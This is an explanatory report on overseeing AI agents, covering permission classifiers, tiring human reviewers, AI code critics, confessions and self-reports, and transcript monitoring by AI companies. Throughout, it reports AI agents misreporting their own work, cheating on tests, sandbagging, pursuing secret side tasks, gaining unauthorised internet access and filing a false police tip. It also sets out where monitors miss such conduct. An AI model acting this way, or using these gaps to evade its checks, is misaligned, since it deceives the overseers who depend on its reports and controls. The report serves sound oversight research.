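Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use in May and June 2026, using sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

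The difference may come from who used each mode and for what work, since users chose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for "sensitive work", where an error is more likely to be serious. The percentages also cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have had more serious harm per session across all sessions, despite its lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't publish how often the systems flagged each kind of session.

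The company's advice is more cautious than its headline comparison. In March it wrote that auto mode was "arguably" a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and in August it still recommended personally reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests in auto mode. The requests covered four kinds of routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs and deleting stale files. Each request had a clear general aim, but many left the scope vague, and the targets the agent was allowed to touch looked much like the ones it wasn't. An AI judge compared each of the 253 resulting actions with an answer key. A person checked 50 of the verdicts and agreed with 44.

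| | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's published rates | 17% | 0.4% |
| Stress test, all actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Stress test, actions the classifier examined | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Part of the gap arises because about 37% of the actions were of kinds that auto mode permits without consulting the classifier. Excluding them lowers the miss rate by about 11 points, but the gap is still 53 points. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of tasks, not to an error in Anthropic's measurement. Anthropic's sample came from ordinary work, while theirs concentrated on the boundary between permitted and forbidden targets.

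In the last row, the classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it examined and 32% of the authorised ones. On these tasks, a block therefore gave no indication that an action was unauthorised, much as a permission prompt shown for every command gives none.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 requests in newer versions of Claude Code and in two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The automatic checkers missed between 54% and 93% of unauthorised actions, largely because 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own.

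In a quarter of the requests, the word "my" is missing, yet Ji and colleagues' answer key still permits only the user's own jobs or files. They describe the key as a mechanical application of what each request says, but that can't be right for these requests. A careful stranger reading the same words would probably have made many of the same mistakes, but the user wouldn't have, which is a good reason to ask the user when the scope is unclear.

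Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which part of the system, whose property and which component the agent could touch. They put the same recorded actions to the checkers again:

| | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
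| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which can't be achieved by moving a threshold. The rates are uncertain, especially for Claude Code, where they come from only 24 unauthorised actions. Three runs on those 24 actions gave 13, 10 and 16 misses. Using a stronger model didn't make up for the missing sentence. A stronger checker for Codex missed 82 of 84 unauthorised actions instead of 77, and one for Qwen Code missed 26 of 35 instead of 25. A stronger model in Claude Code did reduce the misses, but only because it refused to answer the second-stage questions, and the program treats a refusal as a block.

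The added sentence applies to the whole task and marks no particular action, so it isn't a flag. It worked by making the checker's flags more accurate. It also helped the agents, which proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 new runs with the scope stated. However, the researchers wrote the sentences from the answer key, so no limits were missing. Developers writing from memory would forget some limits, and the study didn't test incomplete statements.

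### How many actions to send to a person

Even a well-informed checker will be unsure about some actions, and somebody has to decide how many of those to pass on. In Emre Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the simulation of a tiring reviewer, the chance of catching a dangerous action after *ℓ* requests is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(r_{\min},\; 1 - s \cdot \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

Here *C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring, *s* is the reliability lost with each further request, and *r*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest reliability the reviewer can reach. Turan sets *s* to 0.02 and *r*<sub>min</sub> to 0.2. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous request among the first 25, but has a 50% chance of catching one at the 50th request and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

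The simulation uses 125 agent actions that Turan labelled by hand, 83 of which should not run without approval. An AI model scores each action for risk, and actions that score above a threshold go to the reviewer. Dangerous actions get through if they score below the threshold or if a tired reviewer approves them.

| Capacity *C* | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through | The same, if the reviewer gets everything |
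|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything is worse than sending 64% to 72% in all three cases, but Turan assumed both the shape and the numbers of the fatigue curve.

The result also depends on the risk scores. The reviewer's reliability never drops below 20% in the model, so adding one more action to the end of the queue can only help. Sending everything does harm because harmless actions tire the reviewer before the dangerous ones arrive. If the system chose which actions to send at random, sending more would always catch more. A team with a poor monitor therefore can't assume that cutting prompts will make it safer.

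Anthropic's testers provide the closest thing to real data for this curve. They started at about 17%, while Turan's reviewer starts at 100%, so a model fitted to the testers would show far more getting through at every setting.

Yan tested the effect of showing people fewer prompts. One group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people asked to approve every action, and 14.5 points less than a system in which a model reviewed each action.

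Most of the failures happened at the prompts that remained. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. It isn't clear why they approved more than the people with 18 prompts did. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The rules determined which kinds of action triggered a prompt, but didn't help people judge a particular action.

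Changing what the prompt shows had a larger effect in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). People approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24.2% with one that set out the consequences. Approval of legitimate requests fell much less, from 91.7% to 85.8%. People who got the same facts as a plain chronological log approved 32.5% of unsafe requests, so most of the improvement came from the added facts, and the difference between the two layouts could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, though, and people may read the details less carefully when nearly every request is legitimate.

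### What developers check instead

Most developers already know the risks that a general warning would describe. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 68% were very or extremely concerned that an agent might leak passwords or other secrets, and 62% were as concerned about unsafe commands. Developers who were more concerned or knew of past incidents did not consistently report more careful approval. Those who worked on safety-critical software reported approving actions without close review more often than others did, for six of the seven types of action. These habits are self-reported, and the people who use agents most may have both heard of more incidents and grown more used to the prompts. However, the researchers still found no link between knowledge of incidents and careful approval after adjusting for how much people used agents.

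Even among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers have long reviewed code before using it, but that review comes too late if the agent has already run a command that deleted something.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise agents. The developers set limits before starting, worked out a plan with the agent and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. One, who checked the plan and then the outcome, said, "I don't care what it does in between." Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and they mostly gave agents small tasks that were easy to review afterwards. The interviews were in July and August 2025, and agents now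 work for much longer without a break.

Several developers treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent would do. Others relied on automated tests of the finished code. A failed test works as a flag that shows the developer where to look, and many took a full set of passes to mean that the code was correct. Some developers pointed out that relying on the absence of a flag is only as safe as the tests are thorough. Developers also trusted agents more on unfamiliar work, where they were least able to spot a mistake. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

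However, the developers checked some work more closely than other work. One approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. In effect, they gave themselves category warnings based on how much damage an error could do.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it, because they lose practice and lose track of what the system is doing. If so, auto mode returns control to developers when they are least prepared, since after three blocks, perhaps hours into a task, they have to judge a situation they haven't followed. Mitchell and colleagues draw mostly on studies of other kinds of automation and AI use, and they don't test their proposed remedies, which include deliberate pauses and rotating supervisors. Approving hundreds of routine commands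 doesn't seem to keep people's judgement sharp either, given how few dangerous ones the testers caught. A pause to approve a plan may be more useful, since developers reject plans far more often than they reject commands, and a returning developer can also read the plan to see what the agent was trying to do.

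## AI critics and models that report on themselves

Developers who wait until an agent finishes to review its code still have more code than they can read closely. A second AI, called an *AI critic*, can read the code first and comment on it. Unlike the classifier in auto mode, which blocks an action or lets it through, the critic leaves the decision to a person. It quotes a passage and explains what seems to be wrong with it, so each comment is a flag with a reason.

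OpenAI built an early critic, CriticGPT, based on GPT-4, for the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. The company trains ChatGPT partly on those ratings, so if contractors overlook a bug, the training rewards buggy code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested whether CriticGPT could help contractors notice more bugs.

### Learning from planted bugs

To train a critic, the researchers needed people to choose the best of several critiques. Contractors often disagreed about critiques of ordinary answers, so the researchers had them plant bugs. A contractor added a subtle bug to one of ChatGPT's answers, then described it as if they had found it in a review. The contractor also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries, which made the bugs harder to find. The contractor then ranked critiques of the altered code,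 knowing what a good one should mention. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience also wrote critiques, spending about 50 minutes on each. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because the contractors made fewer comments. Raters also preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself. But a contractor had already caught each of those bugs, so this result doesn't show how CriticGPT performs on natural bugs that people overlook.

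Some evidence on overlooked faults comes from answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". The researchers reopened those in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and in 24% of cases contractors who read the critique agreed that the problem was substantial. When a second contractor rated flawless answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly low rating. CriticGPT was used both to select the answers to reopen and to show contractors what to look for. Its critiques may also have led some contractors to object to minor faults. A group that reviewed the same reopened answers without critiques would have shown how much of the difference came from the selection and how much from the critiques.

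### Bugs found and bugs invented

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 possible critiques of each answer and kept the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \text{predicted quality} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

Raising λ favours longer critiques, much as lowering a monitor's threshold produces more flags.

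In another condition, contractors began with CriticGPT's critique already filled in and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments but seldom added their own.

| Who wrote the critique | Thoroughness | Invented bugs and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

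At a given rate of spurious claims, contractors using the critic were more thorough than the critic alone at any setting of λ. They helped mainly by removing its spurious claims, a task that suits people because checking a claim about one line is usually easier than searching the whole program for a bug. But they added so few claims of their own that they may have stopped searching for bugs themselves, as people did in the laboratory when they saw computer marks on scans.

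The critic did not help on hard problems from programming competitions. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions worked, without running either, and a critique of each solution made no significant difference. The researchers had generated many attempts at each problem to find wrong solutions that looked right, while the critic had only one try to find the flaw. The critic's other tests used short pieces of code, so they don't show how it would handle a bug spread across several files.

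### Why reviewers stay quiet

AI critics now mostly comment on *pull requests*, which are sets of changes a developer proposes to a project. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's current reviewer, which reads every pull request inside the company and by October 2025 handled more than 100,000 a day from outside. The reviewer can search the whole project and run code, which CriticGPT couldn't. In OpenAI's tests, giving a model those abilities helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms.

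The team deliberately accepted a lower hit rate in return for higher precision, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want the reviewer to make a comment only if its expected value is positive. With *P* for the chance that the comment is right, *S* for the cost it would save, *V* for the cost of checking it and *F* for the damage from a false alarm, the expected value is

$$P S - V - (1-P)F$$

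which is positive when

$$P > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another five in lost concentration. A comment that would save two hours if correct is then worth making if it has more than an 8% chance of being right, while one that would save 15 minutes needs more than a 50% chance. The precision a reviewer needs therefore depends on how serious the suspected bug is, and a reviewer that comments on naming and style has to be right much more often than one that comments on data loss.

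Trębacz and colleagues, by contrast, prefer an automatic checker that catches as many mistakes as possible when it grades code during training, even if it raises more false alarms, because those false alarms take up no one's attention.

*OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared its own reviewer with Claude Code on a benchmark of 1,505 reference comments, which gives an idea of how many extra comments a higher hit rate requires. Its own reviewer had a precision of 25–38% and a hit rate of 12–20%, depending on the underlying model. Claude Code reached a hit rate of 23–29% with two of the models, but its precision was only 7–8%. At the middle of each range, OpenCodeReview's reviewer would make about 760 comments to match 240 of the reference comments, and Claude Code would make about 5,200 to match 390, which is about 30 additional comments for each additional match. Under the assumptions above, the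 additional comments would be worth making only if each additional match saved about five hours. The benchmark may exaggerate the problem, since it counts even valid comments as wrong if they match nothing on the reference list.

### What developers do with the comments

When OpenAI's reviewer leaves a comment, the author changes the code 52.7% of the time. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) provides independent figures from 54,713 AI comments in 341 public Python projects. People marked as resolved 72.9% of the comments from GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% of those from Cursor and 54.8% of those from OpenAI's Codex. They may have done so because they fixed the problem or just to close the discussion, so these figures don't measure precision.

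The comparison between tools is also misleading. Codex had the lowest rate, but 89% of its resolved comments were about code that didn't work properly. Copilot commented much more on documentation and alternative approaches, where developers can often accept a small change without much thought. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) found that developers engaged with between 32% and 61% of AI reviews, depending on the tool, and attributed the spread to how teams deploy the tools rather than to quality. Tools that run inside automated pipelines get fewer responses than those that invite a reply.

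Developers' replies give more information about why they reject comments. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. Developers most often rejected a comment because they had written the code that way on purpose, which happened in 112 discussions. The comment was factually wrong in only 67. Many of the intentional choices resemble the benign triggers in security centres.

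Most rejected comments get no reply. People answered 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments in the study, or about 7%. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers mark less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect, but this figure leaves out bad comments that busy engineers ignored, which is easier than marking them as wrong. The reviewer's precision may still be high, because it uses several agents to look for bugs and verify them before posting. Anthropic also reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. This shows that the reviewer comments on more pull requests than people did, but not how many bugs it prevents.

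An AI reviewer may have particular trouble with code written by a similar AI. OpenAI's reviewer and coding agent use the same underlying model. Authors acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by the agent, compared with 53% on those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. In a separate test, however, as they reduced its thinking time, the share of known bugs it found fell faster in AI-written code than in human-written code. The test contained only problems that people had already confirmed, so neither result measures how often the writer and the reviewer both fail to recognise a bug.

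Some AI reviewers also praise faulty text. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested AI reviewers on instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work in a project. The two most substantive AI reviewers caught only 3.2% and 3.9% of the flaws that human reviewers had raised. One file referred to a folder that didn't exist, and an AI reviewer praised the file for describing the folder structure correctly. A person who reads such praise may skip a passage they would otherwise have checked. The study started from flaws people had found, so it doesn't count any that only the AI noticed.

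### What agents report without special training

The agent that did the work can also report on it, and it may have information that is hard to see in the result, such as which files it never opened. Coding agents usually finish with a summary, but it is often misleading. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents told to review sets of files left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a report that claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap.

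*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined reports from agents that had broken a rule. Two models falsely reported compliance in 12 of about 20 cases each. Two others never did, but the study had only 10 and 5 cases for them. Models with more violations tended to disclose them less often, which makes their reports less useful to reviewers.

*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the same pattern across 44 versions of AI models. Each agent worked on a task in which faulty tests conflicted with its instructions, and some cheated. About 83% of the reports from honest runs mentioned the conflict, compared with 51% of those from runs with cheating. If a tenth of runs involved cheating, those runs would account for 24% of the reports that left out the conflict and 6% of the reports that mentioned it. A reviewer looking for cheating should therefore start with the reports that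 leave it out. To do this, the reviewer must know that there was a conflict, and reviewers of real work often don't. Disclosure in honest runs also rose, by a keyword count, from 55% for models released before July 2026 to 87% for later ones.

### Rewarding the confession separately

Models' reports on themselves can be misleading partly because training can reward an answer for looking good. In December 2025, OpenAI proposed a method called *confessions* to address this. After the model answers, a system message instructs it to write a second output that lists what a good answer should have done, states whether the first answer did it, and notes any doubts or conflicts. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault does not reduce the reward for the first answer.

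Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty should be the easiest way to earn this reward, even though the judge can be fooled. Confessing earns more reward on average when the judge is more likely to accept a true confession than to believe a false denial. Confessions are usually easy to verify, since the model can point to the evidence and the judge has to check only one claim.

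The researchers tested the idea on writing tasks with strict limits on sentence length. One task was to write a letter that alternated between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The judge was a weak model, bad at counting, and the writing model learned to add "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training continued, the judge caught fewer of the bad answers. The writing model's confessions went to the same weak judge, but they became more accurate until they reported nearly all of the failures.

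This argument works well for word counts because anyone can confirm a wrong count once it is pointed out. It is weaker for subtle faults. If the judge would believe a denial 99% of the time but misunderstand a complicated true confession 10% of the time, the model scores better by denying the fault. A model could also score well by confessing to small faults and omitting a large one that the judge wouldn't notice.

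Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training, on tests unlike the training tasks. Training made the model much more likely to identify its misbehaviour as a failure instead of expressing uncertainty. When the model hadn't misbehaved, most confessions were already correct and training changed little, so false confessions don't seem to have been a major problem. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the original study as reporting a low rate of missed misbehaviour.

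The exception was a test of deliberate underperformance, where confessions appeared to get worse. The model had learned that a score above 50% would prevent its release. In most of the misses, it reported that its answers were wrong but not that it had given them to stay under that threshold. A reviewer would know that something had failed, but not the more worrying fact that the model had failed on purpose.

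Models also confess less reliably when they have broken an instruction through confusion rather than on purpose. This seriously limits the use of confessions for the pharmacy, where most of the ten bad answers are probably honest factual mistakes. If an AI mistakes a six-hour interval between doses for a four-hour one, it has no reason to confess. Confessions seem better suited to catching shortcuts and broken instructions than mistakes of this kind.

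### Reporting hidden goals

Other researchers have trained models to admit hidden goals. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In half, the model answered a factual question incorrectly and admitted it when asked, while in the rest it answered correctly and confirmed this. The researchers then gave the model a goal, such as obtaining a user's email address while acting as a tutor, and told it to keep the goal secret.

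The original model always denied having a secret goal. After training, it admitted to one nearly every time it had one, and in at most 1% of cases where it had none. Half of the test conversations included a secret goal. If only one in 1,000 did, a 1% false-alarm rate would make about 91% of the admissions false.

The secret goal was also written in the model's instructions, so the training made the model willing to disclose text it could read. That is useful, but easier than recognising a goal acquired during training. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, think it is probably possible to train a model that has bad goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them, even if it is honest.

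This training can also make a model less accurate. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that a model trained this way gave wrong answers to 48% of the factual questions that the original model had answered correctly. It had learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them. Training on the model's own mistakes reduced that figure to 11%, but the improvement in honesty mostly did not carry over to secret goals. They conclude that the first method is suitable only for auditing a copy of a model, not for the version that people use. *Split Personality Training* avoids this kind of damage by putting the honest reporter in a small set of added weights, which are switched off while the main model works.

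A model can also report its own misbehaviour as it happens. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, gave agents a tool for reporting their own scheming. They generated about 400 pairs of example runs in which an agent secretly pursued a side task, and added a call to the reporting tool next to each step that advanced the side task. They then trained the agent on these runs. In 15 new environments, the share of runs in which GPT-4.1 completed an attack undetected fell from 56% to 6%. False reports on harmless runs were close to zero.

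The reports were most useful when each action looked innocent. An agent that prefers one airline for a secret reason books flights that each seem reasonable, so a monitor that sees only the bookings has little evidence of the motive. A monitor as capable as the agent, set to flag 5% of harmless runs, missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that the reports caught. The monitor did as well as the reports or better when the agent downloaded malicious software, which is suspicious in itself. Combining the reports and the monitor worked best against instructions designed to defeat one of them, such as a prompt that described the side task as routine compliance.

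All the training examples came from agents that had been told to misbehave, but the habit carried over to a simulated company where the agent had only a general goal and chose on its own to leak information. This makes the result more relevant to real failures. However, the researchers still had to know what the misbehaviour was before they could label the steps that served it.

### Asking a model about its weaknesses

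A developer might also ask a model what it tends to do wrong, and use the answer as a general or category warning. Some evidence suggests that models can report such tendencies. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a tendency without describing it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to make risky choices. When asked how it tends to choose between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". A model trained on insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure", according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

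Two related experiments suggest that models do more than guess when they report on themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also describes work by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different factors. The models could report those weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data, and they adjusted their predictions when researchers changed that behaviour.

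Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, set a harder and more practical test. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, on problems such as bias, lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objected. Each evaluation contained many situations, and they tested whether a model could predict in which ones it would behave badly more often. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the measured rates perfectly, and 0 that they were no use.

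| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model sees its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model sees the same record | 0.28 |
| The model sees the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
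| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models' descriptions of themselves were almost useless. Asking about AI in general worked at least as well as asking a model about itself, and a different model made better use of the same record. Asking models about themselves mainly made the answers more flattering. They put the rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than when asked the same question about AI agents in general. In one evaluation, a model predicted that it would never give up a correct answer under pressure, on any subject, although it sometimes did. The larger and newer models in the study were no better at describing themselves, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

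These findings are compatible with those of Betley and colleagues. Their models had recently been trained to have one strong tendency and only had to report its direction. Blandfort and Pawar's models had to distinguish between many situations in which nobody had deliberately shaped their behaviour. Most developers who want a list of a model's weaknesses face the second task.

The last row of the table is the most useful for someone writing a warning. On the knowledge evaluation, the average of the other models predicted which subjects a model would do badly on with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.06 for the model's own description. The pharmacy could therefore learn more about where its AI is likely to fail from published tests of similar models than from asking the AI. But in two evaluations of agents following a company's policies, models differed so much that other models' behaviour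 was a poor guide. For such tasks, the pharmacy would have to test its own AI.

### One fault or a general tendency

Recognising a fault in a finished answer is easier than predicting faults in general, because the evidence is available. A model that writes a confession can reread the instructions and the answer, and its internal state may retain some of the reasoning behind the answer. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model has no comparable access to its overall tendencies. When answering a single question, it has nowhere to look up how often it gives in to users across hundreds of conversations.

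Blandfort and Pawar trained each of four models to predict its own behaviour by fine-tuning it on records of that behaviour. The models' predictions improved, but the training also changed how they behaved, so the predictions partly described their behaviour before training. A developer could measure the behaviour again and retrain the model, but it would be simpler to give reviewers the measurements.

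An outside critic can also reread an answer, so a self-report adds something only if the model has information missing from the answer. It has such information when it has skipped a file or is pursuing a hidden goal, but less often when it has made a factual mistake. For factual mistakes, running a critic with access to a reliable source, such as a pharmacy's dosage tables, seems a better use of computing power than asking the model that made the mistake.

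### Reviewers briefed with known weaknesses

A human or AI reviewer could also receive a list of the model's known weaknesses before the review begins. In the closest tests with people, by Cabrera and colleagues and by Mozannar and colleagues, statements about weaknesses helped on some tasks. The added sentence about scope made coding agents' automatic checkers more accurate, but it described the task, not the weaknesses of the model under review.

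*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 55% of surveyed developers used instructions written for their project or team to make the AI reviewer's comments more precise, and 25% updated the instructions or context with feedback from human reviews. Nearly a third said that incorrect comments could result from the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about the project. Such instructions should reduce comments about intentional choices, which were the main reason for rejection in Cynthia and colleagues' study, but the survey didn't measure whether they do.

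A briefing could also make a reviewer overlook whatever it leaves out. CriticGPT was trained on planted bugs, and it similarly learned to omit many kinds of error that were rare among those bugs. Nobody seems to have tested whether a written list has this effect on code reviewers. Researchers could give half of the reviewers a list of the coding agent's usual mistakes, then plant some bugs that are on the list and some that aren't. If the briefed reviewers caught more of the listed bugs but fewer of the unlisted ones than the others did, the value of the list would depend on how many of the agent's real mistakes its developers already knew about.

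## Developers watching their own models, and models that may avoid detection

Teams use AI critics to check finished code. Companies that build AI models also have to monitor what the models do while they work, whether in training, in tests or on tasks from the companies' own staff. A *transcript* records the model's instructions, output and actions in one run. There are far too many transcripts for people to read, so software scans them first and people review what it flags.

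### 481 million transcripts and four incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports figures from a very large search of this kind. Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the open internet.

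Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It wanted to disclose them quickly and relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The set included the fourth incident, which had happened in January.

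The company then searched 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Assuming one transcript per incident, about one in 2.3 million of the first scan's flags was correct. That was tolerable because the flags went to software. The second stage had to be far more selective, because wrongly passing on just one in 1,000 harmless transcripts would have given people about 9,200 to read.

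Finding the same four incidents again is reassuring but a weak test of the hit rate. Even if the four were independent, a search that caught only 47% of such incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. They weren't, because the same outside partner had built all the tests.

Searches like this one find problems afterwards, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that works during a run. It looks for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly obtains internet access. When it flags such behavior, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Auto mode involves the user only after several blocks. Alerting someone at the first flag makes sense if such flags are rare and each one could be serious.

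OpenAI monitors the full course of its internal runs with GPT-6 Astra and similar models, including the models' written reasoning, and requires an alignment evaluation before staff can use a new model. People may not read every run, so the number of missed faults still depends on the monitoring software.

The public learns of confirmed cases when a company decides to publish them. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*, reports that OpenAI disclosed six cases in September, along with a new framework for tracking and disclosing such behaviour. In one, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, in order to obtain a citation. An analyst quoted in the article welcomed the framework but noted that it remains "internal and voluntary".

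### What a system card can warn about

Developers' system cards and risk reports also contain general warnings, such as a statement that a model sometimes works around restrictions. A *system card* accompanies a model's release and describes how the model behaved in tests, including its known weaknesses. A *risk report* periodically assesses the dangers of a company's models. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months.

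In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as significantly harder to *jailbreak*, or talk out of its safety training, than GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to a passage quoted by Transformer, OpenAI "would likely be unable to catch it" if the model covertly tried to *sandbag*, or deliberately do a task badly. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at the company, said he was very worried that Astra was already sandbagging on safety-related tasks.

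That warning is mostly about the limits of the monitoring. If the monitor would probably miss covert sandbagging, a lack of flags is little evidence that the model isn't sandbagging. OpenAI therefore treats the model's underlying alignment as its main protection and monitoring of the model's reasoning as an extra layer.

A warning is more useful when it includes how often the behaviour occurs. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found Claude Mythos Preview circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (single outputs) and behaving in clearly dishonest ways in fewer than 0.0002%. In a million completions, that would be fewer than 100 circumventions and fewer than two clearly dishonest outputs. The true numbers could be higher, because these figures include only what the monitor caught.

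### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. This was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026.

The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how the model reached a page about a homicide that had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the website gave no description of the perpetrator. It left the name and contact fields empty.

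The instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. A monitor that compared the model's actions with its instructions could therefore have let the tip through, much as the coding agents' checkers missed limits that nobody had stated. A self-report would have had the same weakness unless the model recognised the tip as a fault. Anthropic's live classifier, as described, looks for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access, and this test allowed internet access.

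ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the police website flagged the tip as spam and that it never reached homicide investigators, though officials didn't explain why. The spam filter prevented any harm to the investigation, but it also kept investigators from seeing the tip and asking where it came from. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them.

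Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say the company told them on 7 October, while a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". By the police's dates, detection took 72 of the 81 days, so faster reporting after that would have shortened the delay by at most nine days.

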